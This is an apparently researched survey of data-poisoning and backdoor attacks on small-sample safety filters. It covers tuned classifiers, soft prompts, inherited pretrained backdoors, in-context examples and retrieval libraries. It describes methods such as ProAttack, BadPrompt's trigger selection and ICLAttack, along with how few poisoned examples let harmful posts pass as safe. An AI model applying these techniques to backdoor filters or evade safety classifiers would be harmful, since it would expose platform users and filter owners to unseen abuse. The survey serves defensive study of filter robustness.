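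Wang and colleagues tested this idea on images. They made models more data-efficient by training them on altered copies of the training pictures. The new models matched the old ones' accuracy with half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of the data on a set of traffic signs. Their defence was partition voting, in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote on each classification. With the new models, it provably tolerated roughly twice as many poisoned examples on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on the traffic signs. If the conjecture holds, partition voting comes within a constant factor of the limit.

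Defences based on nearest neighbours at first looked like an exception, because in their developers' tests they tolerated far more poison than partition voting when the required accuracy was low. If the conjecture is right, they must have been using a more data-efficient method. Wang and colleagues checked this by building a similar nearest-neighbour method into partition voting, which then tolerated about as much poison.

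A low n raises the limit on how much poison any filter could tolerate, but an ordinary filter may tolerate much less. A model that learns a rule from five correct examples may learn the opposite rule just as quickly from five flipped ones. Experiments with ordinary training have found that a nearly fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough for an attack to succeed as the training set grows, whereas under the conjecture the best possible tolerance can grow in proportion to N.

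### Later proofs, and a problem with noisy labels

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) provide the strongest later support in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*. They studied an attacker who knows which input the filter will judge and can replace a share η of the training examples. Assuming that some rule in a given class fits the clean data perfectly, they proved that the lowest error any method can guarantee is of the order of η × d. Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination, so a class that can fit more patterns is easier to mislead.

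Without an attacker, n clean examples give a guaranteed error of order d/n. The error with an attacker equals this when η = 1/n, or N/n poisoned examples in a set of N. The result therefore has the same scaling as the conjecture, although it concerns the average error over inputs and the hardest distribution for each class of rules.

The theory is little help in judging a particular small filter. Hanneke and colleagues point out that the constants in their upper and lower bounds are far apart, and the lower bound never exceeds an error of 1%. The upper bound is no more informative for a typical probe. Sawtell and colleagues trained a linear classifier with 897 parameters, which has a VC dimension of 897. With one poisoned example among 80, η × d is about 11, which is useless as a bound on an error rate that can't exceed 1. Yet that probe did well with 15 examples. The bounds have to hold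 for the worst possible arrangement of texts, whereas a pretrained model usually arranges them in a way that makes them easier to classify.

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, extended the analysis to data that no rule in the class fits perfectly, as when labellers disagree. They proved that the lowest excess error any method can guarantee, relative to the best rule in the class, is of the order of √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors. Without an attacker it is √(d/n), so the two again match when the poison share is about 1/n. Only randomized methods can achieve the √(dη) rate. When the labels are almost evenly split, an attacker can reverse the outcome of a fixed majority rule with a few changes, and randomness makes the outcome less sensitive to them.

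These guarantees have to hold for every distribution, including those that are almost evenly split. For a single input with noisy labels, the N/n limit can be much too low. Suppose honest reviewers call a certain kind of borderline post unsafe 60% of the time. It takes about 40 labels for the majority to be "unsafe" with 90% probability, so with 4,000 labels, N/n is 100. About 2,400 of those labels are "unsafe", so an attacker has to flip about 400 to produce a tie. If the reviewers were split 51 to 49, n would be about 4,100. With 410,000 labels, N/n would again be 100, but a tie would take about 4,100 flips.

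The ratio of the number of poisoned examples actually needed to N/n rises from 4 to 41, and it keeps rising as the split gets closer to even. No single constant can cover all such cases, so the conjecture can't be a universal limit for noisy labels. Wang and colleagues' proof for classes shaped like overlapping bell curves doesn't rule out this problem, because it too gives only a lower bound on n. N/n is a better guide for clear-cut violations, where almost all honest labellers agree.

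### Attacks on many inputs at once

Suya and colleagues object that the conjecture can overstate the power of an indiscriminate attacker, one who wants to raise a filter's overall error rate. The conjecture allows a different set of poisoned examples for each input. An indiscriminate attacker has to use one set against all inputs, and changes that would reverse the filter's decision on one input may not affect its decision on another. They also argue that many real attackers can only insert examples, which is often weaker than being able to remove or alter them as well.

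Suya and colleagues illustrate the gap with CIFAR-10. When 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, partition voting could not guarantee any correct predictions. But the strongest indiscriminate attack they knew of, which poisoned 3%, only reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 95% to 81%. The comparison is suggestive at best, because a missing guarantee doesn't mean that an attack exists, and the two figures come from differently trained models. They acknowledge that a much stronger attack might exist but consider it unlikely.

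Theory gives the objection firmer support. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) compares attackers who know the test input with attackers who don't. If the attacker doesn't know it and corrupts 0.1% of the examples, some method can keep the error on the order of 0.1%. An attacker who does know it can do far more damage. For linear classifiers, the paper constructs a distribution on which such an attacker can get almost any targeted input misclassified by flipping a fixed share of the labels, however small. This works against any method that becomes ever more accurate with more clean data, once the training set is large enough. The method of Hanneke and colleagues avoids this by giving up some of that accuracy.

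An indiscriminate attacker can still do damage in proportion to the poison share. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) presents an older proof by Kearns and Li that also relies on two indistinguishable policies. Suppose a rare kind of post makes up a share ε of the data. The attacker keeps submitting such posts with the wrong label until both labels are equally common among them, so the filter cannot learn which label is right. This takes a poison share of ε/(1 + ε). For a target error of 5%, that is 4.8%, or about four examples in 80.

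Suya and colleagues' objection barely applies to the fraud attack on the forty-example filter, because the same three flips affected every fraud post. It would matter more if the attacker wanted all five types of harm to get through, since each type would need its own three flips, or 15 of the 20 unsafe labels in total.

Suya and colleagues also point out that n is usually unknown and may not capture everything that makes a dataset vulnerable. They trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and let the attacker insert images with pixel values beyond the normal range. Tripling the allowed range doubled the added error from 2.2 to 4.4 percentage points, although the clean data, and therefore n, stayed the same. Developers might therefore make a filter safer by restricting what outsiders can submit, without making it more data-efficient.

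## Soft prompts tuned on a few poisoned examples

Under the lethal dose conjecture, the best possible filter trained on 80 examples could tolerate roughly one to 16 poisoned ones, depending on how quickly it learns. In attacks on ordinary classifiers trained on 32 to 96 examples, two to ten poisoned examples were often enough to plant a backdoor. Most of these experiments date from 2022 and 2023 and used small models. In some, the attacker also ran the training, so their counts are less relevant to a developer who trains a filter in-house.

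### Prompt wording as a trigger

Developers often build a few-shot classifier by putting every text inside the same short question, such as whether a post is offensive, and reading the label from the word the model predicts as the answer. *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) uses the wording of that question as the trigger. Its attack, ProAttack, uses one wording for some training examples from a single class and another wording for all the other examples. The texts are genuine and every label is correct, so this is clean-label poisoning. The model learns to associate the first wording with the chosen class and then assigns that class to nearly any text in that wording. An attacker who wanted to get harmful text past a safety filter would choose the class "safe".

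The researchers tested the attack on five small training sets. Four had 16 examples per class. The fifth, OLID, which consists of tweets labelled offensive or not offensive, had 24 because the researchers found it harder. With GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, six poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of 96% on SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews), 97% on OLID, 97% on COLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) and 95% on TREC (six types of question). On MR, another set of film reviews, six poisoned examples gave 64% and ten gave 83%.

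The six poisoned examples were a large share of the training data, making up 12.5% of the OLID set and 19% of the sets with 32 examples. They all came from one class, so they made up a quarter of that class in OLID and more than a third of it in the other sets.

OLID is the closest of the five to a safety filter. The table gives the attack success rate on OLID for all four models the researchers tried.

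| Poisoned examples out of 48 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 52% | 71% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| BERT-large | 58% | 72% | 78% | 85% | 97% |
| RoBERTa-large | 44% | 41% | 34% | 68% | 91% |
| XLNet-large | 94% | 67% | 97% | 92% | 80% |

The figures vary erratically with the number of poisoned examples. On XLNet, two worked better than four, and on RoBERTa, six worked worse than two. With so few examples, the choice of which ones to poison and the randomness of training probably matter as much as the number poisoned. It seems safe to conclude that ten poisoned examples out of 48 are usually enough to plant this backdoor and that six sometimes are, but the exact threshold for GPT-Neo shouldn't be treated as fixed.

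A clean GPT-Neo classifier misjudged almost a third of ordinary OLID tweets, so an attack success rate of 52% with two poisoned examples is weak evidence of a backdoor, while 97% with six is strong evidence.

Six poisoned examples reduced GPT-Neo's accuracy on ordinary texts from 69% to 64% on OLID and from 83% to 76% on SST-2. Accuracy rose slightly on COLA and TREC. A developer with a test set of 48 tweets would see the drop on OLID as two or three extra errors. The loss seems to come from the small training set, because when Zhao and colleagues poisoned 1,000 of the nearly 12,000 examples in the full OLID training set, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on two versions of BERT and their accuracy barely changed.

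To use this backdoor, an attacker has to control the wording of the prompt that contains the text. That is plausible when users write their own prompts. In a medical experiment described in NTU Singapore's *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers*, the triggers looked like everyday requests to summarise a radiology report, and 78 to 81% of the time the poisoned model wrongly answered that no treatment was needed. But the developer of a filter normally fixes the wording in code, and the user supplies only the post. Zhao Shuai, the study's first author, suggested in an interview for Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* that an attacker could instead tamper with publicly shared prompt templates, which developers often copy.

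ProAttack can't work if the developer uses the same prompt wording for every training example. For most filters, then, the experiments mainly show how quickly a small training set can teach a false association. They don't show how many posts a malicious user would have to submit, because the trigger was never part of the post in these tests.

### Triggers fitted to each text

*BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022) attacks classifiers that use trained soft prompts. The attacker is a dishonest service provider. A customer uploads a few dozen labelled examples, and the provider trains a soft prompt on them and returns a classifier with a backdoor. The provider starts from a clean pretrained model but controls everything afterwards.

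Earlier backdoor methods worked poorly with so little data. Two of them succeeded in nearly all attacks, but the classifier's accuracy on ordinary texts was only about 50% on two-class tasks, which is no better than guessing. With two others, accuracy fell as the number of poisoned examples rose. A customer would probably notice either problem.

BadPrompt avoids this by choosing its triggers with more care. In outline, it has four steps:

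1. The attacker trains a clean classifier on the customer's examples and uses it to find short combinations of words that it strongly associates with the label the attacker wants.
2. The attacker discards the combinations that the classifier represents in much the same way as texts with other labels, because these would cause errors on ordinary texts.
3. For each text to be poisoned, a small trained component picks the remaining combination that suits it best.
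4. The attacker trains the final classifier on the untouched examples together with the poisoned ones, which carry the attacker's label.

Unlike ProAttack, this method can give poisoned examples false labels. The customer never sees these examples, so the attacker doesn't need to keep their labels correct.

The pretrained model was RoBERTa-large, and the training sets again had 16 examples per class. With two poisoned examples out of 32, the attack success rate was above 97% on three datasets: film reviews, customer reviews, and sentences labelled as subjective or objective. These figures are averages over five different training sets, so they are more dependable than ProAttack's. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed as Cai and colleagues raised the number of poisoned examples to ten. In a separate comparison on four two-class datasets, the full method, which fits the trigger to the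 text, succeeded 95 to 97% of the time, compared with 80 to 85% when the researchers picked triggers at random from the same list.

Some of this success may not come from the poisoning. The attacker selects words that a clean classifier already links to the desired label, so adding them might mislead a clean classifier too. In a safety filter, this would be like surrounding a harmful request with obviously harmless language. The researchers counted only texts that the classifier labeled correctly without the trigger, which excludes ordinary mistakes but not this effect. Measuring how often the same altered texts mislead a clean classifier would show how much the two poisoned examples contributed.

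The fact that only two examples were poisoned also matters less to a filter's owner than it may seem. A provider who runs the training can poison as many examples as they like, limited only by the risk that the customer notices lower accuracy. An outsider who can slip a few posts into someone else's training set has no clean copy of the classifier to search for triggers and can't control how training uses the posts. If an owner does outsource the tuning, reviewing the uploaded examples doesn't protect them, because those examples are clean and the provider does the poisoning.

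### When the model's weights stay fixed

Neither attack used quite the same setup as the soft-prompt filters of Mozes and colleagues, who left PaLM's weights unchanged. ProAttack's original experiments used no soft prompts, and BadPrompt trained the language model's weights along with the soft prompt. When the model's weights are fixed, a backdoor can be stored only in the soft prompt, which has far fewer parameters.

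Training fewer values does seem to help against clean-label poison. In an extended version of the ProAttack study, the researchers repeated the attack with low-rank LoRA, soft prompts and VeRA, another parameter-efficient method. According to Help Net Security, all three substantially reduced the attack success rate, and LoRA largely preserved accuracy on clean data. When the researchers raised LoRA's rank, and with it the number of trained values, the success rate rose again. Zhao Shuai cautioned that the right rank depends on the task. The researchers designed this defence for clean-label attacks, so it may not work as well against flipped labels. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness Against Training-Time Attacks?* adds some theoretical support by mathematically linking LoRA's vulnerability to poisoning and backdoors with its low-rank structure.

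A fixed model offers much less protection when the attacker trains the soft prompt. The best recent evidence is *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), which studied soft prompts for four fixed models that classify chest X-rays or images of tissue samples. The study used 32 images per class and poisoned 5% of them, or about three images in a two-class task. An attacker who trained the soft prompt and the trigger together succeeded more than 95% of the time in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

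The study also reports results for BadNets, an older and simpler attack that stamps a fixed patch on some training images and changes their labels. Its success rate ranged from 15% to 100% and was below 65% in seven of the 12 combinations. These results better indicate what an outsider could do by adding examples, because BadNets needs no control over training. They suggest that a few poisoned examples can sometimes plant a backdoor in a soft-prompt classifier, but much less reliably than the 95% figures imply.

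Khan and colleagues then tried to repair the infected classifiers by training new soft prompts on a small clean set while pushing them away from the infected prompts. The resulting classifiers stayed accurate on ordinary images, but they still gave images with the trigger the attacker's label between 5% and 67% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The new prompts had not been trained on any poisoned images, so the remaining effect probably comes in part from the trigger, which the attacker had optimised to mislead the frozen model. This supports the suspicion that BadPrompt's carefully chosen words would also fool some clean classifiers.

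A poisoned soft prompt can even work on a model it wasn't trained for. Moving one from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP, two models for medical images, reduced the attack's success rate by less than ten percentage points, although moving one from BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP weakened the attack considerably. Someone who publishes a poisoned soft prompt might therefore affect users of several models.

### Attacks on larger language models

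GPT-Neo and RoBERTa are very small by today's standards. *ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 backdoor attacks in more than 1,300 experiments, some on tuned models and others that only put poisoned examples in the prompt. The tuned models included Llama 2 (7 or 13 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B, all adapted with LoRA or a memory-saving version of it.

One of their tasks was detecting hate speech on Twitter, where the attacker wanted hateful posts to pass as normal. Across seven attacks on each of these three models, the success rate ranged from 82% to 100%, and accuracy on ordinary posts stayed between 88% and 94%. Backdoors can therefore still work in a larger model and when training is restricted to LoRA. But 50 of the 500 training posts were poisoned, so we can infer little from these results about whether six would be enough.

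Results varied much more on other tasks. BadNets, which in its text version adds a fixed trigger and changes the label, succeeded 99% of the time against the smaller Llama 2 on hate speech, but only 51.5% on film reviews, 27% on news topics and 8% on a task of sorting descriptions into categories. These last three tasks have two, four and 14 classes, so if the test texts were spread evenly over the classes, a classifier with no backdoor would give the attacker's label to about 50%, 25% and 7% of them. BadNets had apparently failed completely on all three. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the same attack reached 100% on news topics.

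An attack that hid the trigger in the instruction, much as ProAttack does, reached 100% on all of these tasks with both sizes of Llama 2. Liu and colleagues point out that this attack requires more control over the instruction than the other methods. They also found that, on hate speech, inputs with a false trigger set off the backdoor about 10% of the time for BadNets, but 47 to 100% of the time for an attack whose trigger has several parts. An owner would be more likely to discover the latter backdoor by accident.

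In this benchmark the attacker controls the tuning and knows which parameters it changes. The BadNets results are still relevant to an attacker who can only add examples, since the BadNets poison consists of ordinary training data. But they are too mixed for an owner to infer from results on another task whether a particular filter is vulnerable.

Newer work still uses larger training sets. *MetaBackdoor* (2026), for example, mixed 300 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones in most of its classification experiments, and found that the attack still worked with 90. It is therefore still unclear how many poisoned examples it would take to plant a backdoor in a current language model tuned on a few dozen examples in total. A larger model might need fewer because it learns a new pattern from less data, or more if what it already knows about harmful content makes a false pattern harder to teach.

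### Backdoors inherited from the pretrained model

A filter trained in-house on carefully chosen examples, none of them poisoned, can still have a backdoor if the pretrained model already contained one. The attacker publishes a tampered model and waits for other developers to build on it, without needing to know what they will use it for.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) showed how this can work in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*. They trained RoBERTa-large a little further on 30,000 ordinary sentences, teaching it to predict missing words as usual, but to produce a fixed vector in place of its normal output whenever a trigger appeared. A developer who later tunes the model teaches it to turn output vectors into labels, and so unknowingly assigns a label to the attacker's vector as well. Since the attacker can't predict which label that will be, the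 researchers planted six triggers with six very different vectors, so that at least one was likely to produce the label they wanted.

They then tuned the model on clean examples for six tasks, using 64 examples per class for detecting fake reviews and fake news and 16 per class for the others. The attack success rate was 99.6% on hate speech and between 98% and 100% on the other five tasks. Accuracy on ordinary texts was close to that of a classifier built on the untampered model (84% against 86% for fake reviews).

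Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of the six triggers changed the verdict, which somewhat inflates the success rate. As a rough comparison, the best of three randomly chosen groups of words changed 21 to 29% of an untampered model's verdicts on hate speech. So few-shot classifiers are easily confused even without poisoning, but the planted triggers had a much larger effect.

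The backdoor remained about as effective with more clean examples, even at 128 examples per class, or 256 in total for a filter with two labels. The researchers had also searched the untampered model for phrases that happened to mislead it, and those phrases became less effective with more training examples. Tuning can apparently correct a model's accidental weaknesses more easily than a deliberately planted one. Removing words that looked out of place, a simple method related to masking-based detection, reduced the backdoor's success on hate speech only to 88% and lowered accuracy by five points.

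In those experiments the developer's tuning could change all of the model's weights, and the backdoor still remained. Parameter-efficient tuning changes far less. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) tested LoRA on BERT and RoBERTa models whose weights already contained a backdoor, and found that the attack success rate typically stayed near 100%. For example, a RoBERTa classifier for film reviews reached 96% accuracy, but the attack success rate was still 99.7%. The limited capacity that protects a LoRA filter against poisoned examples thus becomes a disadvantage when the underlying model is compromised. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar result for images, where a small prompt module trained only on clean pictures picked up a backdoor from the fixed model beneath it.

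An attacker may also be able to plant a backdoor without publishing a tampered model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) did this in language models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters by poisoning 0.1% of the text on which they were first trained. The models then went through the usual later stages of training on clean data: example answers, preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. With the more effective of two kinds of poison, the backdoor survived all three stages, and the attack worked better on larger models. The target was an agent that writes computer commands, so the success rates don't carry over to a safety filter. But if the backdoor still worked after that much clean training, tuning on a few dozen clean examples is unlikely to remove one. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on ordinary capability tests, so a developer choosing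 a base model by its benchmark scores would not notice the backdoor.

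## Poisoned examples placed in the prompt

When a filter is only a prompt containing a policy and a few in-context examples, a poisoned example doesn't change the model's weights. It affects the filter only while it is in the prompt, but it takes effect as soon as someone saves the edit.

A poisoned example affects the new label through attention, the mechanism that lets the model use earlier words when it processes each word. When the model predicts the label, it draws on the earlier examples and their labels. The poisoned example therefore competes with the correct ones, the policy, and whatever the model learned about harmful text in pretraining.

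### How closely models follow the labels

Early evidence suggested that wrong labels in a prompt hardly matter. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced the labels of in-context examples with random ones, and accuracy barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples helped mainly by showing which labels were possible, what kind of text to expect and what format to answer in.

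A year later, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that this depends on the model. The researchers gave models 16 examples per class from six two-class tasks, including hate speech detection, and reversed a growing share of the labels. Small models' accuracy changed little even when every label was reversed. Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5% for text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, so it was mostly giving the reversed label.

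Whether a model follows reversed labels depends on its later training as well as its size. When every label in the prompt was reversed, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Flan-PaLM, the same models with further training on written instructions, did no worse than guessing. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training models on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the tendency to follow reversed labels.

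Studies disagree on whether small models can learn reversed labels from examples in the prompt. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concluded that they cannot, but in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), models with as few as 1.2 billion parameters learned to swap "hate" and "non-hate". *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed substantially more examples to adopt reversed sentiment labels than to adopt a persona.

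The harm from a poisoned example seems to depend heavily on whether the model could answer without the examples. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) tested Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on working out an unstated arithmetic operation and translating invented words. Models can only guess at both tasks without examples. The prompts contained up to eight examples, one of them wrong. The wrong example reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. When it changed Qwen3-4B's answer on the arithmetic task from right to wrong, the new answer was the one implied by the wrong example 81% of the time. The drop in accuracy also varied with the wrong example's position in the prompt.

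Jiao and colleagues found traces of both rules in the models' middle layers, but the choice between them emerged only in the late layers. In one analysis, a single wrong example raised the final probability of the wrong rule from zero to 22% and lowered that of the correct rule from 53% to 39%.

This suggests that wrong examples harm a safety filter most where the developer most needs examples. A model can recognise a death threat without examples, but it needs them to identify slang terms that a forum has arbitrarily banned. One wrong example about such a ban might do more damage than several wrong labels on obvious threats.

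Models also classify poorly when every example in the prompt has the same label. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six models of up to 8 billion parameters eight examples of a simple task, such as telling descriptions of dogs from descriptions of cats. Qwen3-8B classified 86% of the dog descriptions correctly when the labels were balanced, 42% when seven of the eight examples were labelled "cat", and none when all eight were. The other five models fell to 12% or less, though some had been close to chance even with balanced labels.

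Liu concluded that the models treat the labels in the examples as a complete list of possible answers. In a small Llama model, the right answer could still be read from the middle layers before later layers overrode it. These were base models, not trained as chatbots. In one Llama chat model, using the proper chat format reduced the loss to 18 points, but the benefit varied between model families.

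The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for its tests would contain only examples labelled safe if its three violations were relabelled or deleted. A policy that names both labels would probably reduce the effect, but Liu's experiments didn't test this.

### Triggers in correctly labelled examples

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a prompt without mislabeling any examples. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with a method called ICLAttack in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*. They assumed that the attacker writes the examples for a service such as a spam filter, while users can only submit texts. Each prompt contained 10 to 12 examples. The attacker added a trigger to four to six correctly labeled examples, all from the class the attacker wanted the model to choose. The model then tended to assign that class to any new text with the same trigger. A second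 version used the wording around the text as the trigger, as ProAttack does during tuning.

The results are clearest on the film reviews of SST-2. The first version succeeded 85% to nearly 100% of the time on OPT models with 1.3 to 66 billion parameters, and 87% of the time on the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. Accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed. On three of the smaller OPT models, the trigger succeeded only 1 to 3% of the time when the examples in the prompt were clean, so the poisoned examples clearly caused the effect.

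The results for offensive tweets are less informative, even though they look stronger. On OLID, where the attacker wanted offensive tweets to pass as "not offensive", the first version succeeded 100% of the time on all five OPT models tested. But about 72% of the tweets in OLID's test set are not offensive, so a filter that passed everything would be 72% accurate. Four of the five models were 72% to 74% accurate with clean examples, so they may already have been passing most offensive tweets before the attack. The study gives no baseline for this dataset.

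The backdoor was also sensitive to the trigger's position. Zhao and colleagues found that, on one OPT model, the attack's success rate on film reviews fell from nearly 100% to 20% when they placed the trigger at random positions in the text.

ICLAttack was much less successful when Liu and colleagues repeated it on the chat versions of Llama 2 for ELBA-Bench. Its success rates on the smaller model were 44% on film reviews, 23% on news topics and 11% on the task with 14 categories. These are close to the rates expected with no backdoor, so the attack had little or no effect. Results on the larger model were similar. On spam messages the attack reached 74% on the smaller model, but that filter was only 57% accurate on ordinary messages. The attack is therefore a risk for some models, but its success on OPT is weak evidence that it would work on a current chat model.

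### Altered example texts

*Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tests an attack meant to make the examples in a prompt useless, rather than to plant a trigger. Each prompt contained five examples drawn at random from a training set. In each example, the attacker replaced up to five words with synonyms, replaced up to five characters, or added up to five tokens (words or word fragments), but left the label unchanged. The attacker searched for the changes that most disturbed the vectors an open model computes while reading the example.

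The table shows accuracy when the attacker had altered every example, averaged over the study's five classification tasks.

| | Clean | Random labels | Synonyms | Characters | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 72% | 58% | 15% | 22% | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 74% | 63% | 65% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 81% | 75% | 77% | 74% |

On all three models, altering the texts did more harm than randomising the labels. The attacker could not inspect the GPT models and used changes prepared on Llama 2, which partly explains why the GPT models were harmed less.

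With synonyms, Llama 2 scored only 15% and 19% on the two-class tasks, where guessing would give 50%. It probably often produced something other than a valid label, which a developer would notice immediately. Even GPT-4's loss of about 11 points should show up in an ordinary test. The attack is better suited to degrading a filter overall than to making it miss one kind of content.

The researchers also altered only part of the training set, using Llama 2 and film reviews. Accuracy fell by about 7 points with 10% of the examples altered and by 15 points with 20%. When five examples are drawn at random, the probability that a prompt contains at least one altered example is

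1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% and 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

so the affected prompts lost roughly 17 and 22 points on average. A single altered example in five was often enough to do damage. Adding examples is not a reliable remedy, because *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) found that a larger number of examples can make a model more vulnerable to such changes.

### Relabelled rows in a context of 2,000

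The most systematic recent measurements come from tables of numbers. A tabular foundation model is a pretrained model that receives labelled rows as context and classifies new rows without further training, much as a language model uses examples in a prompt. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested two of them, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, on detecting attacks in network traffic. The context had 2,000 rows, half malicious and half benign. The researchers relabelled some malicious rows as benign and measured accuracy on 1,000 new rows:

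| Poison share | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| TabICL | 99.1% | 99.2% | 88.2% |

These are averages over five trials on one dataset. A second dataset gave similar results at 20%, with 99.6% accuracy for TabPFN-2.5 and 86.9% for TabICL. Accuracy may understate the security problem. If half the test rows were malicious and all of TabICL's errors at 20% were missed attacks, it missed nearly a quarter of the attacks.

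A backdoor needed far fewer rows. The researchers set a few measurements to an extreme value in 10 of the 2,000 rows and labelled those rows benign. Malicious traffic with the same extreme values then passed as benign 96% of the time on TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% on TabICL. With 2% of the rows poisoned, the attack always worked, while accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed above 99%. The trigger was deliberately obvious, so a simple check for extreme values would probably find it.

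Nassiri and colleagues also tried a clean-label attack that filled up to 20% of the context with genuine, correctly labelled rows close to the boundary between the classes. The attack did no systematic harm, but they tested only one way of selecting rows, and the two classes were very easy to separate.

The flipped labels and the backdoor didn't affect XGBoost, a conventional classifier, but only because the researchers trained it on clean rows, so the comparison doesn't show that trained classifiers resist poison better. The percentages also don't apply to a prompt with a dozen texts, where one example is 8% of the set. The results do support the finding from support vector machines that a classifier can withstand many scattered false labels and still be vulnerable to a few coordinated ones.

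### Whether a written policy helps

When a false label contradicts the written policy, the model has a reason to disregard the label, but how much this helps varies widely between models. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) gave models an instruction, such as to answer in a particular language, followed by up to 50 prewritten replies that did something else. Across 16 instructions, the 13 models' average rates of following the instruction ranged from 1% to 99%, and standard capability scores predicted these rates poorly. A filter's developer would therefore have to test the particular model. The test was also harsher than most poisoning because every reply contradicted the instruction, whereas a poisoned prompt usually still contains some good examples.

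The order of the prompt may matter too. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) gave models two conflicting instructions within realistic documents, and they followed the later one more than half the time in 25 of 26 model settings. If the same applies to examples, a policy at the top of the prompt would have less influence than one repeated after the examples. The study didn't test examples, so this is only a guess.

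A policy offers little protection against ICLAttack, because the poisoned examples are harmless texts with correct labels, which don't contradict the policy. When Zhao and colleagues added an instruction intended to counteract the trigger, the attack's average success rate on film reviews went from 94.3% to 94.4%. Adding extra clean examples reduced it to 84%.

An attacker can also target the policy. In ELBA-Bench, an attack that put the backdoor in the written instructions succeeded 100% of the time on film reviews and spam with both Llama 2 models, where ICLAttack had mostly failed. An attacker who can edit the whole prompt has little reason to poison the examples.

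### Examples retrieved from a pool

Some filters choose different examples for each text. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes one from Meta with a library of 7,050 labelled examples. For each text, the filter retrieves the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones, and a tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters reads them before giving a verdict. The library strongly influences the verdicts. On one unfamiliar dataset, adding 1,691 examples from new sources, without retraining, raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.23 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect.

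Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the filter's library to test how closely the filter follows it. The filter then flagged 99.5% of the safe texts that it had previously passed, but it passed only 12.3% of the unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training, which taught the model to recognise harmful content. Blocking harmless posts would thus be much easier for an attacker than getting harmful ones through. The protection probably extends only to harms that the model already recognises, so it might not cover, for example, a new house rule about financial advice.

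Retrieval also makes correct labels more important. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) selected examples for their similarity to the input and found that random labels significantly reduced performance on almost all the datasets tested, whereas they had done little harm in the 2022 experiments.

As in the vote of neighbours, an attacker needs to corrupt only the examples closest to the target. Suppose a library like Meta's contains four examples of a new kind of fraud, and the attacker relabels two of them, 0.03% of the library, as safe. For a new post of that kind, the two most similar "safe" examples would both be fraud, so the prompt would contain two correctly labelled examples and two mislabelled ones. Retrieving two examples with each label at least prevents the prompt from containing only "safe" labels, the situation in which Liu's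 models failed completely.

An attacker who can add texts may be able to write some that the search retrieves for many different inputs. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) planted 10 or 50 such documents in collections of millions and measured how often at least one of them appeared in the top 20 results. The rates varied greatly between search models, so a filter's security depends partly on which search model it uses.

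### Prompts compared with tuned filters

A prompt is easier to corrupt than a tuned filter because the attacker only has to edit text. An attacker with access to the same model can also test many versions in a few minutes, whereas each attempt on a tuned filter requires a training run.

Once the bad examples are in place, however, tuning may make them more effective. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reversed the yes-or-no answers in a task about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. A model given examples only in its prompt struggled to learn the reversed answers, while tuned models did significantly better. In ELBA-Bench, attacks through parameter-efficient tuning also generally succeeded more often than attacks through the prompt, although the attackers controlled the tuning.

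A poisoned prompt is much easier to repair than a poisoned tuned filter. Deleting a bad example from a prompt removes its effect, whereas repairing a tuned filter requires finding the bad examples and training again. According to Chen and colleagues, changes to the Class-RAG library take effect within minutes to hours, while retraining a model takes days to weeks. A developer can also divide the examples among several prompts and combine their verdicts by vote, so that one bad example affects only one vote.

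A reviewer can read a dozen examples in a prompt in a few minutes, but not a library of 7,050. Either way, the developer needs a record of every change, because once an attacker has restored the original text, the model contains no evidence that the filter ever worked differently.

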